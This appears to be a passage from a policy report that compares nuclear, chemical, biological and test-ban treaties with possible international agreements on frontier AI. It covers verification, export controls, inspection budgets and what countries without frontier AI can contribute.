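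It is harder to judge whether Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Moscow controlled the launch codes, Ukraine could not yet maintain the warheads, and a very poor new country would have lost its Western aid by keeping them. Russia might also have attacked sooner. If Ukraine made a mistake, it was to give up the warheads permanently in return for promises whose enforcement depended on the goodwill of the country it feared most. It might have bargained for larger conventional forces, or to hand over the warheads in stages tied to what it received. Sweden, one of the eight non-aligned negotiators of the 1960s, responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by joining NATO in 2024.

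### What the bargain has delivered

The treaty's best result is that few more states have acquired nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. The secret study behind his warning listed eight likely newcomers, according to Carl Robichaud's history in the magazine Asterisk. Four of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) built weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany) never did. Since India's test in 1974, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built their first nuclear weapons.

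The gap between forecast and outcome exaggerates the treaty's effect, because the forecasters mostly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Some of those countries might have decided against it even without the treaty.

Disarmament has gone less well. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986, and about 12,000 now. That is a large reduction, but it started nearly two decades late and came from agreements between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. The downward trend has also stopped. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, China's arsenal is growing fast, and France has announced its first increase in decades.

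The record on sharing peaceful nuclear technology is mixed. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps about 150 countries with cancer treatment, farming and water management, on a central fund of about €100 million a year. Nuclear power has mostly gone to countries that could pay for it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can yield material for bombs. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, another non-holder, which now generate about a quarter of its electricity. But in 2008 the main nuclear exporters lifted their ban on trade with India, which had stayed outside the NPT and built weapons. Non-holders could reasonably ask what benefits they had received for their restraint that India had not.

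Sharing the technology also created part of the danger. Early American exports of civilian equipment sped up the spread of skills and facilities that countries could use for weapons. Asterisk notes that the treaty still allows a country to build enrichment plants and come very close to a bomb.

Members review the treaty roughly every five years and normally try to agree on a final document by consensus. The last three conferences failed:

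- **2015:** The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a deadline for a conference on the Middle East zone, because Israel, which is not in the NPT, had not agreed to it. The zone was part of the price for the 1995 extension.
- **2022:** Russia alone blocked the document, over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied.
- **2026:** The conference ended on 22 May after four weeks of talks overshadowed by the war in Ukraine, the strikes on Iran, Iran's breaches of its inspection duties and the end of New START.

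*Three Strikes*, a paper from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes the failures as a symptom of a bargain that looks increasingly one-sided. It adds that the treaty has not collapsed, since its duties remain in force. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed document, and the treaty survived. Many countries without nuclear weapons have meanwhile supported a separate treaty that bans the weapons outright.

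### Whether it was really a bargain

NTI takes the usual view that the NPT is a "grand bargain" in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for technology and disarmament. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture series, calls this view diplomatically convenient. It argues that experts in the late 1950s worried mostly about American plans to share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other NATO members, and about small nuclear powers dragging large ones into war. If so, the original deal was that countries would neither supply nor accept nuclear weapons, and those without them would gain a safer region in return.

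A different explanation is that the superpowers used protection and pressure to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. After 1974 the United States renewed its guarantees to allies that stayed non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both of which depended on American protection, to stop their weapons programmes. Nuclear exporters also tightened their controls. According to Asterisk, these pressures explain much of the restraint, but a widely shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more.

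Non-holders' behaviour gives some evidence about which view is right. If they had joined the treaty mainly in exchange for disarmament, many should have left during the 1970s and 1980s, when arsenals nearly doubled. None did, and North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Security and pressure therefore better explain why countries stay. Countries show their disappointment with the bargain by refusing new obligations. After inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA offered stricter inspections under an Additional Protocol. About 140 states have accepted it. Brazil has not, and declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

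The motives also varied by country. West Germany and Japan cared most about protection, while Ireland and Mexico cared most about restraint by their neighbours. For states that wanted reactors, access to fuel and equipment mattered most. A negotiator who offered all of them the same package would give some more than was needed to win their agreement and fail to persuade others.

### An AI treaty copied from the NPT

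If the United States and China signed such a treaty in 2027, they would promise not to hand over the weights of frontier models or the chips for training them. All other members would promise not to train frontier models and would open their data centres to inspectors. In return, those members could use American and Chinese models over the internet, and the United States and China would promise to negotiate limits on their own AI development.

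Brazil would give up little by signing at first, because it has no frontier developer, but it would also gain little. The NPT made Ireland safer because it addressed the danger of new nuclear states, whereas the main danger from frontier AI for the next few years comes from the companies that already build it. If a system trained in California escaped control, Brazil's signature would not have helped. Brazil's remaining risk would fall only if the countries with frontier AI kept their promise to limit themselves, and the equivalent promise in the NPT, to disarm, is the part of that treaty that has worked worst. The case for signing would improve as cheaper training allowed others to build frontier AI.

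Some features of the nuclear bargain carry over to AI. Few actors hold the technology, it has civilian and military uses, and advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes controlling chip exports much as exporters control uranium. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Sharing the benefits could be easier than with nuclear power, because a country can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights, whereas a reactor brings nuclear material with it. But the supplier can cut off access to the model instantly.

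Four differences make the transfer harder.

A government that signs the Non-Proliferation Treaty can carry out Article I by itself. An AI treaty would need laws that bind private developers, which earn money by selling access to their systems abroad.

AI has more general uses than nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and which a country can prosper without. Few countries would expect to prosper without AI, so giving up its development or losing access to it would be a much larger sacrifice.

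Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be downloaded once its weights are published. A promise not to transfer frontier models would therefore have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their models, which poorer countries rely on for cheap AI. An AI version of Article I would take away part of what an AI version of Article IV was supposed to provide.

**Countries that hold frontier AI are hard to list reliably.** A nuclear test has a date and seismometers record it, but no comparable event marks when a country acquires frontier AI. A threshold of computing power could miss an efficient developer. A cut-off date like the NPT's would soon leave the list outdated. Moonshot AI, for example, makes China's leading downloadable model and was founded only in 2023. The frontier also moves, so a country could be a holder one year and a non-holder the next even if its own capabilities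 stayed the same.

### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare three ways states could control advanced AI. The first, "NPT+", would restrict the technology to a small club, add rules for how its members use it, and compensate everyone else. They consider it the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. It suits great powers because it protects their lead and spares them intrusive inspections.

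The same qualities make it unattractive to non-holders, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it would probably divide the world into haves and have-nots. It would also take constant effort to maintain. Excluded countries press for access, companies want to sell to them, and both pressures grow as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with a much looser arrangement.

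NPT+ works best if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, an extra warhead added little, so they could agree to cap their arsenals. If each more capable AI system brings another large advantage, the club's members will keep racing and taking risks, and excluding everyone else will not make the world safe.

The second option is verified limits on development, which would bind holders as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes one version, which would halt dangerous advances everywhere while leaving today's applications in use. For non-holders, such limits are the most direct way to reduce the risk at its source. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of great powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology that had no substitute.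 These powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union cheated anyway. The United States accepted limits on missile defence when the technology hardly worked, and withdrew when it looked more promising.

Inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it before the cheater gained a decisive lead. Each side would also consider what position it would be in if the agreement collapsed. A cap could even make a race worse by keeping rivals close together, so that a small violation might put one of them ahead.

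The study is too pessimistic about inspections. It states that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. But under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory for years, and the Soviet Union did the same outside an American one. This shows that rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors when they want a deal, though not that they would give up something irreplaceable, since both countries had many other missiles.

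The third option is to have a single international body do the dangerous work. An American government committee proposed this for nuclear energy in March 1946, in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, because peaceful and military work look too similar and national rivalry would undermine the inspectors. It proposed that an international authority instead own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Violations would then be easy to recognise, because nobody else would be allowed to run such a plant.

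Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan in December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

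Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one study which concluded that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and another which found that secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics also weakened support. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If he was right, no terms would have won Soviet agreement. Even so, the order of the steps was a defect, because the Soviet Union had to give up its chance of a bomb while the United States still had one.

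For AI, the body could control advanced chips and run the largest training projects itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would need less intrusive inspections than a cap, because inspectors would only have to look for large concentrations of chips outside the body, not judge the purpose of each training run. But one state could capture the body, or the body could seize power for itself. One safeguard would be technical "keys" that let major powers block any training run. If only Washington and Beijing had keys, however, other countries would have no control over the body. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too early to choose among the options.

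### The critics of the comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects nuclear models altogether, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. It also argues that AI has no input as controllable as uranium or plutonium, because smugglers already move advanced chips, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Finally, it argues that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its quality. It concludes that it would be more useful to strengthen the bodies that set standards for fields such as aviation, medicine and telecommunications.

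The argument about chips is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay. The NPT's own controls only made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gave governments time to change their minds. AI's value may not keep rising gradually. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, and treaty supporters are mainly worried about that case. Aviation-style standards would help Kenya buy safe medical software, but they would not specify when an American company must stop a training run.

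Others see a role for new institutions but reject a single nuclear-style solution. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's founders for an "IAEA for superintelligence" by predicting several overlapping institutions instead of one. Countries that do not build frontier AI could struggle to take part in that arrangement, since a small foreign ministry cannot send experts to every institution.

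Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because negotiators can learn from it what to avoid, as with the Baruch Plan. The review also reports an argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China do not yet agree that AI poses a similar danger.

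Some of the critics' objections apply to nuclear technology more than to arms control in general. The chemical industry, for example, is private, global and overwhelmingly peaceful, its products are in almost every home, and many of its factories could make ingredients for weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention still covers the industry and provides for inspections.

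## Equal rules and unequal bills: the chemical, biological and test-ban treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for all 193 members, whereas the NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons and bans the rest from having them. Members bound by the same rules can still pay very different amounts. Malta had no chemical weapons, so it files some paperwork and pays a small yearly fee. The United States had about 28,000 tonnes of nerve and mustard agents and spent roughly $40 billion destroying them.

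The chemical, biological and test-ban treaties give every member the same rights and duties, but their costs fall very unequally. An equal burden could mean either the same amount of money for each member or the same share of what each can afford.

### Possessors pay

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. *Article IV* of the convention required members with stockpiles to open every storage site to inspectors, begin destroying the weapons within two years and finish by April 2007, ten years after the convention took effect. Each member with stockpiles pays to destroy its own weapons. It also pays for the inspectors who monitor its storage sites and destruction plants, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise.

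A country that possesses chemical weapons pays for inspections until the last weapon is destroyed, so it saves money by finishing early. But the inspectorate had to send invoices after its visits, and slow payment contributed to a cash shortage in 2001. A possessor-pays rule for AI would bring no such saving from early destruction, because inspections would continue for as long as the frontier models existed, and nobody expects the United States or China to destroy theirs.

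Countries with chemical weapons accepted the rule partly because they already wanted to get rid of them. In 1985, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, which the Army then expected to cost about $1.7 billion. A country with nuclear weapons had little use for nerve gas. Frontier AI is extremely useful to those who have it, so they would probably resist an open-ended bill much harder.

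Possession is also sometimes a poor test of responsibility. At the end of the Second World War, the Japanese army left hundreds of thousands of chemical shells in China. Charging the country where the weapons are located would have made China, the victim, pay. The convention therefore has a separate rule for abandoned weapons, under which Japan pays. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for models whose weights an American or Chinese company has published and which are now on computers all over the world.

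A member may exempt from the possessor-pays rule any weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985, and then no one has to pay to destroy them. These weapons can still hurt people. After 1945 the Allies sank large quantities of German mustard gas in the Baltic, and Danish fishermen have since been burned by lumps of it that came up in their nets.

The rule doesn't apply to the ordinary chemical industry either. Factories that handle large amounts of certain chemicals must declare them and admit inspectors. The inspectors make about 240 of these visits a year, and all members share the expense. A country with a large chemical industry and no weapons, such as Germany today, therefore gives inspectors far more access than most members do. Countries outside the superpower arms race also helped to design the system. More than five years before the convention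 opened for signature, the Canadian government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), prepared by the University of Saskatchewan, examined what inspectors would have to do at stockpiles, destruction plants and civilian factories.

### Help for members, trade limits for outsiders

A member attacked or threatened with chemical weapons can ask the others for help under Article X of the convention. The organisation's director-general must start investigating within 24 hours and normally reports within another 72. The Executive Council then decides by simple majority whether to send more help. No country can veto that decision, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council could veto action under the promise of protection against nuclear attack that the Council welcomed in 1968.

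Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must offer help in advance, by paying into a voluntary fund, agreeing to supply equipment, or declaring what it would send if asked. The convention sets no minimum, so an offer can be tiny. The help includes gas masks, detectors, antidotes and medical advice, but not military defence. Ukraine has received protective equipment and training in this way, yet according to the Australia Group (2026), three successive OPCW reports have confirmed the use of riot-control agents against it on the battlefield, which the convention forbids.

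Countries outside the convention face limits on trade. These depend on which of three lists, or schedules, a chemical is on.

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin | None |
| 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | None since April 2000 |
| 3: large peaceful uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | The buyer's government must certify that the use is peaceful |

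These limits put pressure even on the United States. Before the Senate voted on the convention in April 1997, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The limits did little to persuade North Korea, which had few chemical exports to lose and still has not joined.

### Who paid in Russia and Syria

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile in the world, when it was struggling to pay its soldiers. The United States spent more than $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye, in south-western Siberia, and Germany, Britain, Canada, Italy and others paid for equipment there or at other sites. They helped partly because they feared theft, since many of the shells at Shchuchye were small enough for one person to carry. Russia still paid most of the total. The convention allowed the destruction deadline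 to be extended by up to five years, to April 2012, according to IAI, an Italian research institute. Russia and the United States, which also had a large stockpile, both missed that date too. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Other countries did nearly all the work of destroying Syria's chemical weapons. After sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and said that it could not pay to destroy them. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals away, an American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with the rest. Article IV does not exempt poor countries from paying to destroy their weapons, and the Executive Council can waive only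 the cost of inspections. Other members paid because they preferred the expense to leaving the chemicals in a country at civil war.

The countries that paid for the 2013–14 operation to remove Syria's chemical weapons did not get an honest declaration in return. The Australia Group reports that in May 2026 the OPCW announced a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment from the former Syrian government's secret programme. The new government, in power since December 2024, is helping the inspectors. The operation was still worthwhile because it removed chemicals the old government could have used, but it shows the danger of paying a country that holds such weapons before anyone can check what it has kept.

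The countries that now have frontier AI could easily afford their own inspections. An exception like Russia's would matter later, if cheaper training allowed a poor country to build a dangerous system. Other countries might then sensibly pay it to stop, although each payment would give the next country a reason to claim that it was poor.

### The biological treaty and its missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also treats every member alike, but it has no inspectors and only a handful of staff. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the convention failed to detect the programme, which defectors eventually exposed. The equal rules therefore restrained only the members that obeyed them, while the Soviet Union gained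 an arsenal.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the negotiations in Geneva, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. But members have spent decades arguing over what the treaty entitles them to, and its lack of inspectors makes the argument harder to settle.

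Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives members the right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. It also requires them not to hamper one another's development. Non-aligned countries strengthened the article during the original negotiations, and many developing countries now read it as a duty to provide active help. Most exporters read it as a more general commitment to cooperate, which leaves them free to choose their partners. When researchers counted a few years ago, only twelve countries and the European Union had ever filed a report on what they do under Article X.

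The Australia Group is the main target of the complaints. Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with Western ingredients and equipment. The group's members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on lists of sensitive chemicals, organisms and equipment, but each government decides for itself whether to grant export licences. Many non-members have adopted the lists voluntarily, and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally committed to following them.

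Suppose a vaccine maker in Cuba orders a large fermenter from a German company. The same vessel could grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, so Germany refuses the licence. Cuba can object that it belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention and has a right under Article X to buy equipment for peaceful purposes. Germany can reply that Article III forbids it to help anyone make biological weapons, and that it cannot know how the Cuban plant would use the fermenter. The convention has no inspectors who could visit the plant and report on it, so Germany relies on its own suspicions, and Cuba has nowhere to appeal.

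Cuba's complaint about the procedure seems stronger than a demand to abolish export controls. Members that sell this equipment have a legal duty to be careful, but a group of suppliers that writes the lists and decides every case by itself will look discriminatory to its customers even when its decisions are sound. Exporters of AI chips have the same problem. A buyer that opens its data centres to inspectors will expect easier access to chips in return.

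### The collapse of 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspectors. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete compromise text. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected violation. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that over 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported using the text as the basis for a final decision.

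The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), published by the US government's International Information Programs, gives two reasons: the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, and it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, also argued that a cheat could hide substantial work in places it did not have to declare. He accused other delegations of trying to use the talks to weaken export controls such as those of the Australia Group.

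The objection about hidden work was partly right. A weapons laboratory can be small, and inspectors could not have visited every building where somebody might grow bacteria. Supporters answered that inspections need not catch everything, only make governments unsure whether they could cheat undetected. The United States accepted a similar argument for chemical factories, so the value of its biotechnology secrets was probably a major reason for its refusal.

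The United States may not deserve all the blame. Some arms-control specialists thought the talks would have failed anyway, because several countries would have refused any text that left the Australia Group in place. But the American refusal meant those countries never had to show whether they would compromise. It also showed how much one country with valuable technology could do to stop a treaty that most of the others wanted.

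The objection about business secrets would be even stronger for AI, because an inspector with access to model weights could copy the whole product, while a biological inspector might learn a company's manufacturing process.

### Where the biological talks stand in 2026

Members returned to verification in earnest only in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, chaired by Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has a remit that includes verification, a scientific advisory body, and a mechanism to organise the cooperation promised in Article X. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report.

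The remaining text contains many of the old disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, and others want to keep their sovereign right to refuse it. In August the delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers, but only by recalling what earlier conferences had said. The United States questioned references to legally binding verification, while India wanted any verification to be equal and non-discriminatory.

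They also disagree about money. The cooperation fund was originally going to draw on compulsory dues, but negotiators seeking consensus made contributions voluntary. The Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to pay into the fund and said that otherwise it was unlikely to contribute by itself. The United States objected to donors that are not members of the convention.

CBW Events also describes a simpler disadvantage of small countries. When the chairman split the talks into parallel groups, some delegations could not follow them all because they often had only one person available. Sponsors had paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. That helps, but it does not give a foreign ministry the staff to prepare its position.

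The last scheduled session began on 7 December 2026. That day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned delegates that AI was increasing the danger from biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The working group decides by consensus, so any member can still block its recommendations. Even if the group agrees on them, they still go to a review conference in 2027.

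### A test ban that non-holders watch over

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has much better verification, and countries without nuclear weapons did much of the work on it. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of seismic experts. An underground explosion shakes the ground somewhat differently from an earthquake, but one country's instruments may be too far away to show which it was. The group worked out how stations in many countries could exchange their readings and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When serious political negotiations began in 1994, diplomats could start from a tested design.

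The test-ban treaty's monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is finished, and most of it is already working. The stations record tremors, detect sound waves in the sea or air, or filter the air for radioactive particles. Palau, with some 18,000 people, hosts one of them. A richer country could not simply replace it with a station at home, because the network needs instruments all over the planet. Every country that has signed the treaty can have the data, so it doesn't have to trust an American or Chinese account of an explosion. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

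Thirty years after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force are still missing. All 44 countries had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026, as LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports, but the total does not affect whether the treaty enters into force.

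The entry rule was meant to prevent a ban that left out the countries most likely to test. India saw the rule as an attempt to force it to join, and also complained that the treaty set no deadline for nuclear powers to disarm. The negotiating conference worked by consensus, and the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by a large majority.

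India's complaint shows how equal rules can leave countries in very different positions. The United States had already exploded more than 1,000 nuclear devices and could use that experience in computer simulations, while India had exploded one. A worldwide ban on training larger AI models would have a similar effect. It would apply equally to the United States and Brazil, but the United States would keep the models its companies had already trained.

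By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries. It took effect in April 1997, before Russia ratified it that November. No single country could block it, but a treaty can't do much about a danger if the countries that cause it don't join. The test-ban negotiators guarded against that problem by requiring specific countries to ratify, and their treaty has never taken effect.

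### How inspection agencies divide the bill

Most international agencies start from the UN scale when setting members' contributions. The scale is the percentage of the UN budget that the General Assembly assigns to each country. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets these shares for 2025 to 2027. Each share is based on national income, reduced for countries with heavy debt or income per head below the world average. No country pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

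The chemical and test-ban agencies adjust these percentages because their memberships differ slightly from the UN's. At the chemical agency, countries that possess chemical weapons also pay for inspections of them. The test-ban agency charges countries that have signed the treaty, even if they have not ratified it, and a country that pays for a monitoring station itself may be able to count part of the cost towards its dues. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the test-ban agency is also short of money, which threatens its monitoring.

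Nuclear-weapon states have no duty under the NPT to admit inspectors, but they pay a large part of what the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, spends on inspecting other countries. They pay fairly willingly because each new nuclear power would threaten their own position. Developing countries argued that they should not have to pay much for inspections that mainly served other countries' security, and for decades the agency "shielded" poorer members from part of the cost.

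In 1984, 36 members paid 98.5 per cent of the safeguards budget, which covers inspections, according to IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990). Most of the others paid a sum frozen at its 1976 level. Cuba later suggested considering nuclear capacity as well as income, for example by counting a country's reactors, its nuclear weapons or the days inspectors spent there. The formula that members set out in IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1995) used only income and size:

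- A member qualified for shielding if its national product per head was below a third of the average in the fifteen richest members.
- The ten largest contributors could not qualify, however low their income per head.
- A shielded member paid half its normal share of the safeguards budget and did not have to pay for any growth in that budget beyond inflation.
- The remaining members made up the difference in proportion to their normal shares.

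In 2000 members decided to end shielding. IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) gave the better-off shielded members seven years to reach their full share and the least developed countries 25 years. By 2026 the discount has almost gone, and the least developed countries pay 88 per cent of their normal share of safeguards costs, according to IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The same document proposed a safeguards budget of €172 million out of a total of €439 million.

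IAEA members must help pay for safeguards inspections, but much of the agency's help with medicine, farming and energy is funded by voluntary donations. Indonesia's delegate objected to this difference in 1995 and asked for technical aid to be financed on the same footing as inspections, according to an IAEA record of the debate. Inspections now depend partly on donations too. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that donors may gain too much influence over the agency's priorities, and names the United States and China among the large donors. An AI inspectorate that relied on donations from these two would depend on money from the countries it most needed to inspect.

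### Splitting a $500 million AI inspection budget

Suppose an AI inspectorate with the same members as the UN needs $500 million a year. It could use the UN scale, or it could shield poorer members under the IAEA's 1995 formula. The shielded column below assumes that qualifying countries together owe 13 per cent of the budget on the UN scale, a rough estimate from national incomes. Under the formula they would pay 6.5 per cent. The other members' combined share would rise from 87 to 93.5 per cent, so each would pay about 7.5 per cent more.

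The last column shows charges based on each country's share of AI computing power, using Epoch AI's figures for the United States (72 per cent) and China (10 per cent) and assumed figures for Germany (1 per cent) and Kenya (0.001 per cent).

| Country | UN scale | Shielded scale | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110.0 million | $118.2 million | $360 million |
| China | $100.0 million | $107.5 million | $50 million |
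| Germany | $28.5 million | $30.6 million | $5 million |
| Kenya | $185,000 | $92,500 | $5,000 |
| All others | $261.3 million | $243.6 million | $85 million |

The UN scale is familiar and hard to manipulate, since a country would have to misstate its national income to lower its bill. But it gives a country little reason to limit how much inspection it requires. If inspecting new German data centres added $10 million to the budget, Germany would pay about $570,000 and the other members would pay the rest. Under the UN scale, China also pays almost as much as the United States, which has about seven times as much AI computing power.

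Shielding would save Kenya $92,500 a year, which is unlikely to decide whether it joins. Brazil, India and Mexico would together save about $9 million, more than a quarter of the total savings, because they have larger bills to halve. China's income is low enough to qualify, but the ten largest contributors are excluded; without that exception, its bill would fall to $50 million. Shielded countries would have a reason to vote for more inspections, especially if they were exempt from paying for budget increases, while the other countries would have a reason to hold the budget down.

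Charging by computing power comes closest to the possessor-pays rule, but it rewards countries for hiding chips. If China left a third of its chips out of its declaration, it would save about $15.5 million a year. Smuggled chips are what the inspectors would most need to find. The inspectorate would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Norway counted as American or Norwegian. If it counted as Norwegian, companies that moved chips abroad would also shift the charge for them to the host country.

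The charge would hardly slow AI development, since even $360 million is about 0.05 per cent of what four American technology companies are expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. A larger concern is that the United States would supply 72 per cent of the budget and could cripple the inspectorate by withholding payment. The UN's 22 per cent ceiling reduces that danger, but it also means the richest member pays less than its share of world income.

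If the United States and China also wanted a veto over the inspectorate's decisions, other members could ask them to pay extra for it. The five permanent members of the Security Council already pay a surcharge on peacekeeping. Under the United Nations peacekeeping scale for 2025, the United States owes 26.16 per cent of the budget and China 23.79 per cent, each about 19 per cent more than its ordinary rate. On a $500 million budget, those rates would come to about $131 million and $119 million. One draft AI agreement would have the members of its council pay the whole budget.

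The chemical agency's practice suggests combining two ways of charging members. Suppose $300 million was spent on inspecting data centres, charged according to each country's computing power, and $200 million on shared laboratories, training and analysis, charged on the UN scale. The United States would pay $260 million, China $70 million, Germany about $14 million and Kenya $77,000. Each country would pay more of the cost of inspecting its own chips, but could still lower its bill by hiding some. To remove that incentive, the inspectorate could calculate bills from chipmakers' sales records instead of members' declarations, and set the penalty for undeclared chips well above the fee avoided.

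## What countries without frontier AI can contribute

Chipmakers' sales records could keep an inspectorate's bills accurate, but only if someone shared them. Nvidia's records are in California, but TSMC, in Taiwan, also knows how many chips it has made for Nvidia, and an inspector could compare the two counts. Taiwan could refuse to share TSMC's count, and no other government has it. The count would therefore be a contribution, meaning something an agreement needs and the giver could withhold.

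An endorsement is a statement of support for an agreement, which would work much the same without it. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Spain signed, but developers would have tested their models the same way if it had not.

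Some joint statements contain promises that could count as contributions if they are kept. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format, and the governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Norway, for example, will have contributed something once it has such a channel and people use it. Joining a treaty can also be a contribution if the treaty's rules make a country's participation necessary. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until Egypt ratifies it, though it does not need Fiji's ratification.

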